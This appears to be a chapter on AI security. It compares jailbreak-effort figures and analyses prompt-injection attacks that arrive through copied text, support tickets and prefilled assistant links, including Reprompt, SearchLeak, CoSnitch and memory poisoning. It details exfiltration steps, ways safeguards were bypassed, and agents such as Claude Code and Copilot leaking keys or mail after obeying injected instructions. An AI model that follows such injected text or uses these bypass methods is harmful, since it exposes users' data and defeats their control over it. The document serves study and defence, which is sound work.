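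AISI's best-known comparison involves two unnamed models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The institute attacked both with requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. A publicly known technique worked on the first model, but the second required a new technique and about 40 times as much expert effort. Later figures come mostly from hacking requests. AISI tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) and GPT-5.6 for the July system card.

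The non-profit FAR.AI measured cost in dollars instead. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports a search that combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques and tried 1,500 attacks on each of four models. FAR.AI counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

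| Tester and model | Requests | Conditions | Effort to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, first unnamed model | Biological misuse | Expert using a known technique | 10 minutes |
| AISI, second unnamed model | Biological misuse | Expert developing a new technique | Over 7 hours |
| AISI, GPT-5.5 | Hacking | Expert; OpenAI changed the safeguards afterwards | 6 hours |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 | Hacking | Experts who could see policy wording and classifier labels | Often a matter of hours, in every round |
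| FAR.AI, Grok 4.5 | Weapons and hacking | Search through combinations of known techniques | About $58 |
| FAR.AI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Weapons and hacking | The same | About $278 |
| FAR.AI, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Weapons and hacking | The same | None found; above $14,200 |

The AISI rows are not comparable enough to show that progress stopped at six or seven hours. The subject changed from biology to hacking, and the testers of GPT-5.6 had information that would have sped up their search. Without an earlier hacking figure measured in the same way, the table can't show how much the hacking safeguards improved. The GPT-5.5 figure also describes a version that OpenAI later changed, and AISI could not check the final version because of a configuration problem.

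The time needed to jailbreak a model can vary as much between subjects as between generations of models. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, the head of AISI's attack team, says that one model took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests, though he calls time a rough metric. Across providers, jailbreaking the latest models at the time took between about 30 minutes and five hours. For some harmful requests, AISI needed no jailbreak because the model just answered.

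General intelligence doesn't seem to explain much of this. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition and found an R² of 0.097, so the scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes the improvement mainly to the effort developers put into safeguards. This fits FAR.AI's results, in which models available at the same time differed in cost by a factor of more than a hundred.

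FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6, but AISI found them in every round. FAR.AI recombined published techniques and describes its standard as a minimum. AISI's experts could watch the safeguards react and design new attacks around them, so a model that passes FAR.AI's test can easily fail AISI's. Expertise also made attacks more successful in FAR.AI's own tests on Grok 4.5, where 1,000 randomly assembled attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks and 500 expert-guided attacks produced 385.

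Computing power has not replaced that expertise either. OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark with the best jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak reduced the model's ability by almost nothing. With the safeguards on, the success rate was 10.0% at first and zero after OpenAI adapted them to this attack. AISI still found other jailbreaks and expects that further testing would find more like them.

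OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but refusal rates can't be converted into the hours an expert would need for a successful attack.

Fixed sets of prompts can also make a new model look more robust than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one such set that attacking models had written to beat earlier GPT models, which therefore did worse on it. The company also ran a test closer to a real attack, with attackers that adjusted their approach over several turns. When the attackers had *n* attempts, Astra passed only if it avoided giving unsafe help in all *n*. It again did better than its predecessors, even though OpenAI had not used those attackers in its training. Both tests left out the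 production classifiers, which an attacker on the real product would also have had to get past.

All these figures measure the effort of finding a jailbreak, which may be very different from the effort of using one. If an expert spends seven hours finding a jailbreak and 1,000 people copy it, the search averages about 25 seconds per user. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has drafted a scheme that separately rates how easy a jailbreak is to discover and how easy it is to deploy, as well as how much it adds to an attacker's abilities and how widely it applies. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scheme before then.

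An attacker who shares a jailbreak risks losing it, since one that 1,000 people use is more likely to reach the provider, who can then block it. Some people keep their discoveries private for this reason, according to The Spokesman-Review. He can share jailbreaks for a downloaded model without this risk, because nobody can patch the copies.

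## Attacks through copied text and relayed messages

A web page's author can change the text that a user copies from it. If Ana copies a paragraph from the page and pastes it into her assistant, any text the author added reaches the model as part of her message. She may never have seen that text, because she assumes that the clipboard holds the words she highlighted.

### How the copied text comes to differ

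One method uses an ordinary browser feature. When a visitor copies something, the browser notifies the page, and a script on the page can change the text before it reaches the clipboard. News sites have long used this to add a link to copied passages, and an attacker's script uses it to add a payload. The page itself looks the same, so Ana would find nothing wrong with the paragraph however carefully she read it there.

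The attacker can also put the payload in the paragraph, in a tiny font or in the same colour as the background, so that Ana selects it with the rest of the text. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) relies on such styling so that the chatbot reads text the victim doesn't see. But most chat boxes discard the styling of pasted text, so the payload becomes visible as soon as Ana pastes it.

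Invisible characters stay hidden even then. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes some characters that most programs do not display. One group of them mirrors the English alphabet and punctuation, so an attacker can write a whole invisible sentence, and telling Ana to check what she pastes would not help. If the application doesn't remove these characters, they reach the model, which may or may not be able to read them.

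With the other two methods, she has a chance to notice the payload because it is in the input field before she presses Enter. However, she has little reason to reread a passage she has just chosen, and the field may show only a few lines of a long one.

The text box doesn't record where text came from, so whatever the page added gets the user role along with the rest of the message. The model can't solve this by ignoring instructions in pasted text, because people often paste instructions they want it to follow.

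### Samoilenko's attack on ChatGPT

In 2023, the software engineer Roman Samoilenko demonstrated the clipboard method in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*. Greshake and colleagues cite his exploit for user-driven injection. In a harmless example, he pasted a text about raccoons with a question about it. The text had a request for the numbers from one to ten planted in the middle, and ChatGPT added them to its answer.

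A more serious version stole data from the conversation:

1. A visitor copies text from the attacker's site, and a script adds the payload.
2. The visitor pastes the text into ChatGPT and sends it.
3. The payload tells ChatGPT to end its reply with an image from the attacker's server, and to write part of the conversation into the image's web address.
4. The visitor's browser requests the image, and the request delivers that part of the conversation to the attacker.

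The image was a single transparent pixel, so the reply looked normal. The payload could also instruct ChatGPT to add such an image to every later reply in the same chat, which would send the attacker each new question as the visitor asked it.

The visitor only had to believe that she had copied the text she highlighted. It is much easier to deceive her about this than to persuade Ana that a stranger's prompt will tidy up her records, because the visitor doesn't have to trust the attacker's advice or even know that he is interested in her assistant.

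Samoilenko tested the version of ChatGPT released on 14 March 2023 and gave no success rate. He warned that the attack was harder than it sounded. The same payload could work once and fail the next time, and results also depended on the topic of the chat and the payload's position in the text. Getting ChatGPT to send the user's previous prompts or code was fairly easy, but getting it to send passwords or access keys was very difficult. The user might also notice something odd if ChatGPT was responding slowly. He built a public site where people could try the attack on their own chats, but he did not report any real victims.

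### What has changed since 2023

OpenAI began to restrict the images in December 2023. The day before the security blog Embrace The Red published *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, its author still managed to steal a consenting person's conversation this way. Willison (2023), writing under the same title, called the fix "a bit weird". ChatGPT could still show images from other sites, but it now checked whether each address was safe before loading it.

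The security company Tenable (2025) found a way round the check and told OpenAI in December 2024, but OpenAI had not deployed a fix when Tenable published its advisory. In May 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that ChatGPT still automatically loaded images from web pages it had summarised and displayed links from those pages as if they were its own. Permiso, which found this, had used the summarise function in Firefox, so the route was indirect, but the leak worked in much the same way as Samoilenko's.

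Models may also have become harder to persuade. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains* found that chatbots often rejected a direct request to send personal information through a web address, so its attack directed the chatbot to a second page containing jailbreak text. The experiments used only fictitious personal information.

These changes affect what the payload can do after it arrives. Browsers still let a page alter copied text, because legitimate sites use the feature too, and a payload that can get an assistant to send email does not need an image.

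### Imprompter

Samoilenko's payload was in plain English, so a user who read the pasted text would probably have spotted it. In *Imprompter*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for payloads that a model could follow but a person could not understand, even after reading them in full. The payloads they found are jumbles of symbols and word fragments from several languages.

In their example, a job applicant finds such a prompt on a website where people share prompts. She believes it will improve her cover letter, so she pastes it into a chat that contains the letter. The reply looks empty, so she assumes the prompt doesn't work. But the reply contains an invisible image whose address has carried her name and contact details to the attacker.

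A program finds these prompts by trial and error. It starts with a readable instruction to collect personal details and put them in an image address, padded with stray punctuation. It then replaces the instruction piece by piece. Let $c$ be the conversation so far, $x$ the prompt, and $y$ the exact output the attacker wants. The program tries to find a prompt that minimises

$$L(x) = -\log P(y \mid [c; x])$$

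averaged over a set of sample conversations. $L$ is low when the model is likely to write $y$ after reading the conversation and the prompt. A small error at the start of the image code would ruin the attack, so Fu and colleagues add an extra penalty for mistakes there.

At each step, the program uses the model's weights to estimate which replacements would help, tests a random selection of them and keeps the best. The researchers can make the result unreadable by banning English words from the replacements, so the program has to write the instruction in other languages and symbols. Most searches took less than a day, and one graphics card was enough for the smaller models.

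The method needs a model whose weights are public. Fu and colleagues tuned their prompts on Mistral-Nemo and GLM-4-9B, then tried them on Mistral's Le Chat and the Chinese service ChatGLM, two live chatbots that probably ran on similar models. In two other tests, neither on a live product, they attacked Llama 3.1 70B in an assistant they had built and made images that worked as payloads against a small Google model.

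For the personal-data test, they took 25 real conversations about jobs, visas and other applications, and put in fake details where the dataset had blanked out the real ones. They ran each prompt once per conversation on the live products:

| Product | Prompt | Replies with a correctly formed image address | Share of sent terms that were personal data | Share of the personal data that was sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
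| Le Chat | Unreadable | 100% | 70.4% | 41.2% |
| Le Chat | Plain English | 44% | 80.2% | 48.2% |
| ChatGLM | Unreadable, first version | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| ChatGLM | Unreadable, second version | 92% | 34.7% | 63.0% |
| ChatGLM | Plain English | 40% | 89.1% | 48.1% |

The last two columns count only the replies in which the image address was correct. Counting the failures as well, the unreadable prompt extracted about 41% of the personal data from Le Chat and the plain one about 21%. Tuning the prompt therefore roughly doubled the data the attacker obtained and also hid his purpose. The conversations contained 7.4 personal details on average, so he would get about three from each with the unreadable prompt.

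The paper's abstract gives a success rate of nearly 80% for Le Chat. Fu and colleagues measured 79.8% on their own copy of the model, but 70.4% on the live product. Both figures are the share of sent terms that were correct, not the share of attempts that worked. They slightly understate the attack's accuracy because the prompt also asked for the topic of the conversation, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer.

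The first ChatGLM prompt produced a correct image address 96% of the time, but the text it sent was always a piece of the prompt itself. An assessor who checked only whether the assistant contacted the attacker's server would have rated this prompt as highly successful.

Nobody tested whether people would paste such a prompt. Willison (2024), in *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details*, says the idea is to make users easier to trick by hiding what the prompt is for. That seems plausible for people used to copying prompts they don't understand, but a jumble of scripts might well put others off. Fu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could instead dare people on social media to see what the prompt does. Those people would only have to believe that trying it was harmless. When the attack failed, the chatbot usually listed the extracted keywords in its visible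 reply, which might have made a user suspicious.

The researchers told Mistral about the problem on 9 September 2024. Mistral rated it as medium severity and stopped Le Chat from displaying outside images four days later. The researchers confirmed that the fix worked. They contacted the ChatGLM team on 18 September but needed several attempts to get a response, and the team had only begun work on a fix when the paper came out in October. The researchers do not report any use of the prompts against real victims.

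### A colleague asks for help

An attacker can leave a payload visible and readable if it looks like work. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher sent an employee a phishing email, asking them to run a prompt that was ready to paste into Claude Code.

The prompt read like a routine task description, but its set-up steps included instructions for Claude to read the employee's access keys for Amazon's cloud service, encode them and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. Anthropic then repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the keys in 24 of those runs.

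The employee could have read the whole payload, so the attacker had to convince them that the request was ordinary collaboration and that every step belonged to the task. Anthropic argues that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. That may be a little generous to Claude, since a contractor who understood the step might have asked why anyone outside needed the keys.

Once Claude had the prompt, the attack succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%. This result doesn't show how many employees would paste the prompt, because Anthropic describes only one who did.

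Anthropic also reports that attackers succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 on a prompt injection benchmark. The tests are too different for a direct comparison, but a large gap makes sense because Anthropic's model-level defences judge an action largely by whether the user wants it, and here the user had submitted the request. Anthropic calls this attack a direct prompt injection because the text came through the user. But the attack is user-mediated because the attacker wrote the text, and an assessor who classed it with ordinary jailbreaks would overlook that an employee was deceived.

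After the exercise, Anthropic staff shared the working prompt on Slack, the company's internal chat service, to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the prompt could now reach them without anybody pasting it. The company added a distinctive string to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked up the text. Anthropic does not report any harm from the exercise.

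Criminals already use similar requests to get people to install malware. Graphika's *Malicious Commands* (2026) describes Google ads for fake Claude Code and ChatGPT installers. Following their instructions can infect a computer with software that steals private information. IT-Online reports that in March 2026 the security company Kaspersky found a fake installation page that looked identical to Claude Code's real one. Other attackers used shared conversations on Claude's own website, according to teiss, and Anthropic banned the accounts.

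These are real campaigns, but they are not prompt injection, because the victim runs the malicious software on her own computer and no model has to be deceived. They suggest that attackers find it worthwhile to send people instructions that those people don't understand. Sending a prompt for a coding agent instead would be a small change, since the agent can run commands too.

### Relaying through support staff

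A support worker's job is to read text from strangers and act on it. An outsider who writes a support ticket can't normally see the company's internal records, but the worker often can. If the worker runs an assistant on the ticket, the outsider's text may cause the assistant to use the worker's permissions.

An injection in a customer's message is user-mediated if a support agent pastes the message into the chat box as her request, and indirect if the assistant opens the ticket itself. Either way, the attacker only has to convince her that the ticket is ordinary. Training her to distrust strangers' text would be of limited use because she has to process it all day.

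Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) demonstrated the indirect version for the security company Cato Networks in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. They targeted Jira Service Management, Atlassian's help-desk software. MCP is a standard way to connect AI models to other software. Atlassian had launched its MCP server the month before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks*.

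The attacker submitted a help desk ticket, which a support engineer processed with an AI assistant connected to Atlassian's MCP server. The payload in the ticket made the assistant collect internal data that the attacker wasn't allowed to see and write it into the ticket, where he could read it. He never used the MCP server himself. Blocking outside images would not have helped, because the data left through the help desk's normal channel for answering customers. The engineer could have seen the ticket, and perhaps the leaked data afterwards, but by then the attacker could have read the data too.

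The demonstration used Atlassian's real products, but the researchers staged the incident. They did not give a success rate or report any real victims. They also described, but did not demonstrate, a longer attack in which someone takes over a business partner's email account and submits a request that makes the assistant add a link to every open issue. An employee later clicks the link and gets malware. Waizel and colleagues found many public help desks with a Google search, but this doesn't show that those companies let an assistant act on the tickets they accept. Cato sells a product for controlling such assistants, so it has an interest in making the threat look widespread.

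Zenity Labs, another security research group, demonstrated an attack on a software developer in August 2025. Companies often connect Zendesk, which handles support emails, to Jira, so that an incoming email automatically becomes a Jira ticket (Willison, 2025, *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets*). The attacker therefore only had to send an email. The developer used Cursor, a programming tool whose AI agent could read both the ticket and the company's code.

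The encoded payload was presented as part of an error report, so the developer would have seen what looked like technical data. The decoded text told a story about a "rotten apple" in the code, described the apple in a way that matched a secret key, and asked the agent to look it up on a website, which would send the key to the attacker. The text did not mention passwords or keys. Direct attackers use similar disguises to avoid refusals, but this one also had to get past a developer.

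The security company Snyk (2025) analysed the case and classes it as indirect injection. Zenity made a video of the attack, but neither Willison nor Snyk mentions a victim outside the demonstration. Zendesk had turned the email into a ticket automatically, so the developer might have been the first person at the company with a chance to question it.

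## Attacks through links that fill in the prompt

A web address can carry text for the page it opens. The address of a search results page, for example, usually contains the search terms, often after the letter "q" and an equals sign, so anyone who opens it gets the same search. Many AI assistants accept prompts in the same way. When a user opens such an address, the assistant's page puts the text after the "q" into the input field. Microsoft lists Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok among the assistants that allow this.

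The feature has legitimate uses. Ana could bookmark a prompt she runs every morning, or a help page could offer a button that asks her assistant about a product. But whoever writes the link chooses the prompt, and the link leads to the assistant's genuine site. If Ana hovers over the link, she sees a long string that is hard to read, because web addresses replace spaces and much punctuation with codes.

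### Filling the field or sending the message

Some assistants only fill in the prompt field and wait for the user to press Enter. Others send the prompt as soon as the page loads, so the assistant is already answering by the time the user sees the prompt.

ChatGPT used to send such prompts automatically. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) describes a link with a prompt instructing ChatGPT to answer only "yes" from then on and to save that rule in its memory. An attacker could also use the prompt to request a summary of a web page containing further instructions, so a short link could bring in a long payload. Tenable reported the problem in April 2025. OpenAI's first fix did not solve it, and in July the company said it had added protections based on a browser signal that shows whether a visitor came from another site.

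Claude's website filled in the prompt from a link but left the user to press Enter. Luz (2026) reports in *Claudy Day* that researchers at Oasis Security could add text to the link that was invisible in the input field but that Claude still read when the user submitted the prompt. The user would see only an ordinary prompt. A second flaw let an attacker spread the link without emailing it, by buying a Google ad that displayed a genuine Claude address but redirected the user to the prefilled page. Anthropic has fixed the invisible-text flaw.

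*PromptFiction* (Luz, 2026) describes a link that opened Claude Desktop, the app that runs on the user's computer. The app sent the prompt without waiting for the user, and Claude acted on it at once. The prompt could begin with a friendly request for help with a trip and continue below the visible part of the text field. According to Oasis Security, the payload could make Claude upload an earlier conversation to the attacker's own Anthropic account, even if the user had connected no other tools. On a computer set up for programming, it could run the attacker's code.

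Since Anthropic's fix, the prompt stays in the field until the user presses send. This is an improvement, but the user still has to read past the friendly opening to notice any malicious instructions.

### Why a click is easier to get than a paste

To get Ana to paste a prompt, the attacker has to convince her that it will do something useful. She then has to copy it, open the assistant, paste it and send it, and she may lose interest or notice something odd at any step. If a link sends the prompt automatically, the attacker only has to convince her to open the link, for example by describing it as a shared document or a delivery notice. She doesn't need to know that it involves an assistant.

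The usual phishing advice helps little here, because it teaches staff to check whether a link leads to a genuine site, and this one does. Filters that judge a link by its domain will generally let it through for the same reason.

In the earlier formula for the expected number of victims, $a$ is the share of people who act. For a prefilled link it can be split into three parts:

$$a = c \times l \times s$$

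where $c$ is the share who click, $l$ the share of those who are logged in to that assistant in that browser, and $s$ the share of those whose prompt is then sent. Suppose an attacker reaches 10,000 people, 10% click and 60% of those are logged in. If the link only fills the field and half of them press Enter, $a$ is 3%. If it sends the prompt automatically, $s$ is 1 and $a$ is 6%. With the earlier illustrative values for the other factors (the model obeys in 30% of runs, and half of those accounts hold something worth taking), the attacker can expect 45 victims with the first link and 90 with the second. The pasted prompt in the earlier example produced 30.

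The value of $l$ depends heavily on the audience, because each link works on only one product. It may be close to 1 in a company that gives everyone the same assistant, and very low when the link is posted to the general public.

$m$, the share of runs in which the model follows the attacker's instructions, should be about the same whether the user clicks a link or pastes the prompt.

### "Summarize with AI" buttons

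Ordinary companies already use prefilled links to influence other people's assistants. In February 2026, Microsoft published a study of the practice, which it calls AI recommendation poisoning. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post. When a reader clicks it, her assistant opens with a prompt to summarize the post and remember the company as a trusted source. She gets her summary, so nothing seems wrong. If she later asks for advice on the kind of product the company sells, the assistant may favour that company because it has stored the instruction as her own preference.

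Microsoft researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. They found about 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, including one that sold security products. The companies came from more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. Many of the prompts were instructions to treat the company's website as an authority in its field. The most aggressive were written to save a whole advertisement, including product features, in the assistant's memory of the user.

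These buttons count as user-mediated injection under the test of whether the user would have entered the text if she had read and understood all of it. Some readers might not mind the second half, but one who only wanted a summary would presumably have left it out. The attacker barely has to deceive the model, because people ask assistants to remember things every day and developers don't train models to refuse a request to remember a website.

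The study counted attempts, but it doesn't show how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the text or whether it changed any recommendations. Microsoft says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in Copilot. Microsoft's example of a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier because of a poisoned memory is hypothetical.

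Microsoft also calls this a one-click attack because most major assistants let a link fill in the prompt. But one click is enough only if the assistant also sends the prompt automatically. Otherwise the user has to press Enter, and she will see the request to remember the company before she does, if she reads that far.

All the senders Microsoft found were real businesses, not hackers or scammers. This probably explains why the practice was easy to find, since a company that regards it as marketing has little reason to hide it. The Decoder names two free tools that make the practice easy: CiteMET, which supplies ready-made code for the buttons, and AI Share URL Creator, which generates the links. Their promoters call them a "growth hack". The Decoder also shows a real website with buttons for six assistants.

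It is hard to tell how common the practice is. Microsoft thinks it is already widespread, but 31 companies seem too few to show that. The researchers may have undercounted, though, because they looked at links in email, which would not include a button that exists only on a web page. All the prompts they found contained phrases such as "remember" or "in future conversations", and Microsoft recommends searching for those same words to detect the links. If the researchers searched that way themselves, they would also have missed any prompt with subtler wording.

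A promotional memory could also help attackers unconnected to the company. Many of the sites had comment sections or forums, and Microsoft warns that an assistant that treats a site as trustworthy may treat strangers' posts there the same way, including posts that contain hostile instructions.

### Reprompt and the check that covered only the first request

Attackers can also use a link to steal data. *Reprompt*, published by the data-security company Varonis in January 2026, describes an attack on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for consumers. When the victim clicked a link to Copilot's real site, Copilot ran the attacker's prompt in her logged-in session as if she had typed it.

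Copilot had two safeguards against leaking data through a web address. It generally would not open an address without a good reason, and it could remove sensitive details from an address before opening it. The researchers got past the first safeguard by presenting the request as a puzzle that the user needed help with. They got past the second by asking Copilot to do everything twice, because that safeguard covered only the first request. In one test with an address containing a secret phrase, Copilot removed the phrase on the first attempt but sent it on the second.

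The attacker's server could send Copilot instructions one at a time, so the link did not have to list what the attacker wanted. When Copilot opened the address, the server replied with a further instruction, and Copilot's next request delivered the answer and fetched another instruction. In the demonstration, the instructions had Copilot send, in turn, the user's local time, her location, what it had learned about her and a summary of her last conversation. Each question could depend on earlier answers. If she mentioned her industry, for example, the next question could be about her work.

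The prompt in the link told Copilot to follow whatever instructions an unknown server sent back, so someone who found the link afterwards would not know what the attacker had taken. The prompt would still have looked peculiar because of that instruction. Varonis is right that searching the link for words such as "password" would miss the theft, but searching for instructions to visit an outside address might catch it.

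Microsoft fixed the problem and told SecurityWeek that it was working on further safeguards against similar techniques. Varonis reported that business customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot were not affected.

### SearchLeak and company accounts

Five months later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) showed that a link could also inject a prompt into a business version, through the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. The "q" parameter in the link was meant for search terms, but Copilot also followed instructions placed there. An attacker could have Copilot search the victim's mail and write what it found into the address of an image. Samoilenko had also used an image to get data out of ChatGPT in 2023.

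Microsoft had protections against this, and the researchers needed two more flaws to get past them:

1. Copilot converted any page code in its answer into harmless text, but only after it had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it requested the image before Copilot had made the code harmless.
2. The browser would load images only from approved sites, and the attacker's server was not one of them. Bing was. Bing's image search opens any picture address it receives, so the browser asked Bing for the image and Bing's servers then contacted the attacker's, with the stolen text in the address.

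The attack needed all three flaws. The injected prompt put the attacker's image into the answer, the delay kept Copilot from making it harmless, and Bing kept the browser from blocking it. The last two are kinds of web flaw that security teams have known about for years.

Varonis demonstrated the theft by extracting an email title that contained a security code. It says an attacker could also have reached the victim's calendar and any files she could open in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's storage services for companies. That follows from the access Copilot had, but the demonstration covered only one email title. A stolen login code would be useful only for a short time, so the attacker would need the victim to click the link soon after he caused the code to be sent.

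Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory dated 4 June, lists the flaw as CVE-2026-42824, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It states that Microsoft had fully mitigated the flaw, that customers did not need to take any action and that nobody had exploited it.

Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) reports that the same weakness allowed a similar one-click attack on Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, which can search Jira and connected services such as Slack and Google Workspace. The researchers rarely had to get round any safeguard. Rovo's own research agent could browse the web, so an attacker could use it to send data out. Atlassian's site filled in the name of the victim's organisation if the link left it out, so an attacker could send the same link to employees of many companies. Atlassian has fixed the flaw.

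### CoSnitch and the second parameter

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) reports that in Copilot Personal, the "q" alone filled in the field and left the user to press Enter, but a second, undocumented item in the address made Copilot send the prompt when the page loaded. In the account of Reprompt, however, the "q" was enough to send the prompt, and Varonis doesn't explain the difference. Microsoft may have changed the product in between, and an assessor can't assume that a link that only fills in the field today did only that last month.

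The researchers found the second item by questioning Copilot. They asked how a prompt might run without the user, and Copilot's replies gave reasons why that was impossible. They based each new question on the previous reply, until one reply named the item while describing how Microsoft had disabled it. They tried the item and it worked. The questioning was a direct prompt attack in the researchers' own session, and it gave them the missing part of an attack on other people.

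Once the prompt ran, it could use any service the victim had connected to Copilot, such as Gmail, Google Drive, Google Calendar or OneDrive. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email that contained a password in plain text. It then put the data into a web address and opened that address, using its normal ability to open web pages. In a company's monitoring tools, this would look like any other page Copilot had fetched for a user.

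The CoSnitch flaw was in the consumer product, although Varonis presents it as a danger to businesses. The flaw would expose a company's data mainly if employees had connected their work accounts to that product. This is plausible, but Varonis does not measure how common it is.

Varonis reported CoSnitch to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft released the fix on 18 August 2026. Reprompt became public between those dates, so for about seven months anyone could read how a link had once taken over Copilot Personal while CoSnitch, another way of doing it, still worked.

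### What remains after the tab closes

A user who sees her assistant doing something strange will probably close the tab, but that would not have stopped Reprompt or CoSnitch. In both attacks, the prompt kept running after the victim closed Copilot, presumably because it ran on Microsoft's servers. SearchLeak needed the victim's browser to display the answer and request the image, so closing the tab early enough should have prevented the leak. However, she would have had only a few moments to do so, and no particular reason to act quickly.

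An entry in memory lasts much longer, and *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) notes that the assistant receives it as trusted context. If a user has 500 conversations a year and a false recommendation is relevant to one in 20, a single click could influence 25 answers a year with no further action by the attacker.

The stored text can also be more harmful than an advertisement. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes a web page that instructs an agent to remember that the user prefers to skip two-factor verification. The agent saves this, and later sessions skip the check. In another version, a document instructs the agent to save a false exemption the next time the user answers "yes". The agent asks the user an innocent question about the document and saves the exemption when she says yes.

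In the CoSnitch research, Varonis got Copilot to save an attacker's instruction permanently by hiding it in a web page that the user had asked Copilot to summarise. That part of CoSnitch was therefore an indirect injection. Varonis says that a prompt sent through the link could also write to memory, but its tests of the link focused on stealing data.

The saved instruction had no expiry date and remained even if the user changed her password, ended all her sessions or set up her device again, which are the steps a company normally takes after an account takeover. In one example, the researchers used a memory to make Copilot describe a known software vulnerability as posing no risk. A security team that relied on that answer might leave the vulnerability unfixed.

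### How the four compare

| | "Summarize with AI" buttons | Reprompt | SearchLeak | CoSnitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks needed | One, plus Enter if the assistant only fills the field | One | One | One |
| Data within reach | None taken; the prompt tries to add to memory | Personal details, past conversations and memory | Mail, calendar and company files that the user can open | Connected mail, files and calendar; past conversations and memory |
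| After the tab closes | A saved memory stays until someone deletes it | The theft continues | No continuation reported; the browser has to display the answer | The prompt runs to the end |
| Fix | Microsoft has added protections to Copilot; effects vary elsewhere | Microsoft has patched it | Mitigated by 4 June 2026 | Patched on 18 August 2026 |
| Evidence of real use | About 50 prompts from 31 companies; successes not counted | None reported | Microsoft lists it as not exploited | Microsoft and Varonis know of none |

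EchoLeak, an earlier attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, needed no click at all, but it did not use a prefilled link.

Only one of the four attacks has evidence of real use, and it takes no data. The other three take data but have no known victims. Researchers may have found the flaws before criminals did, or there may be victims who don't know. Victims would rarely notice, because the link leads to a genuine site, the assistant uses access that the user has given it, and the traffic looks normal. Microsoft runs the service, so it is better placed than its customers to find such cases, and its statements that nobody exploited SearchLeak or CoSnitch deserve some weight. However, those statements depend on Microsoft being able to tell an attacker's link from the many harmless ones.

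Criminals could probably have found at least one of the flaws. For CoSnitch, Microsoft credits one of its own employees, an outside researcher and Varonis' Lior Adar in separate entries. If they worked independently, three parties found the flaw before Microsoft fixed it. An attacker who also found it would have had no reason to report it.

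## What access each route needs and gives

An attacker using SearchLeak would have needed no account at the victim's company but could have reached the mail and files she could open. An attacker who types his own prompts usually needs an account and can reach only what that account can open.

The table compares the routes for the workplace assistant. The direct attacker is a temporary worker with a staff account, the user-mediated attacker has posted a prompt for Ana to paste, and the indirect attacker has emailed her an invoice.

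| | Direct | User-mediated | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed beforehand | A staff account | A pretext and a way to reach Ana | Her email address, or another place her assistant reads |
| Whose permissions apply | The attacker's | Ana's | Ana's |
| Data within reach | His own mail and files, and anything open to all staff | Whatever Ana's assistant can open, including the contracts | Whatever Ana's assistant can open, including the contracts |
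| Whether he sees the answer | Yes | Only if the payload sends it to him | Only if the payload sends it to him |
| Number of tries | As many as the company and the provider allow | Usually one per person | One each time an assistant reads the text |
| Who appears in the logs | The attacker | Ana, as the author of the request | Ana, with the invoice listed as something the assistant opened |
| How long the effect lasts | Until he loses the account | Until the task ends, or until someone deletes a saved memory | As for user-mediated, but the invoice can also set off the attack again |

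### Getting in and getting data out

A staff account takes effort to get and ties the attack to a name. The other two attackers only have to put text in front of a person or her assistant. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, the attacker needed only to post a comment on a public website or buy an advertisement, which he could target at one bank's customers. The researchers tried nine kinds of payload on agents that operate websites and report success rates of 80% to 100%. These rates measure success once an agent has read the text, not how often an agent would come across it.

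What Ana's assistant can access depends on where it runs. Shapira and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. An agent installed as an extension in her everyday browser can use the sites she is logged in to and, if she has allowed it, her files. An agent that opens a fresh browser on her computer starts without her logins but can still read her files. An agent on a provider's remote machine normally has neither, although some save the user's login after the first use. A payload that could empty her mailbox through one product might therefore fail in another because the agent isn't logged in to her email.

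One payload makes an extension join a video meeting with the camera on. It works only if the user has already allowed the camera on that meeting site, so the attacker is using a permission she gave to a site she trusts.

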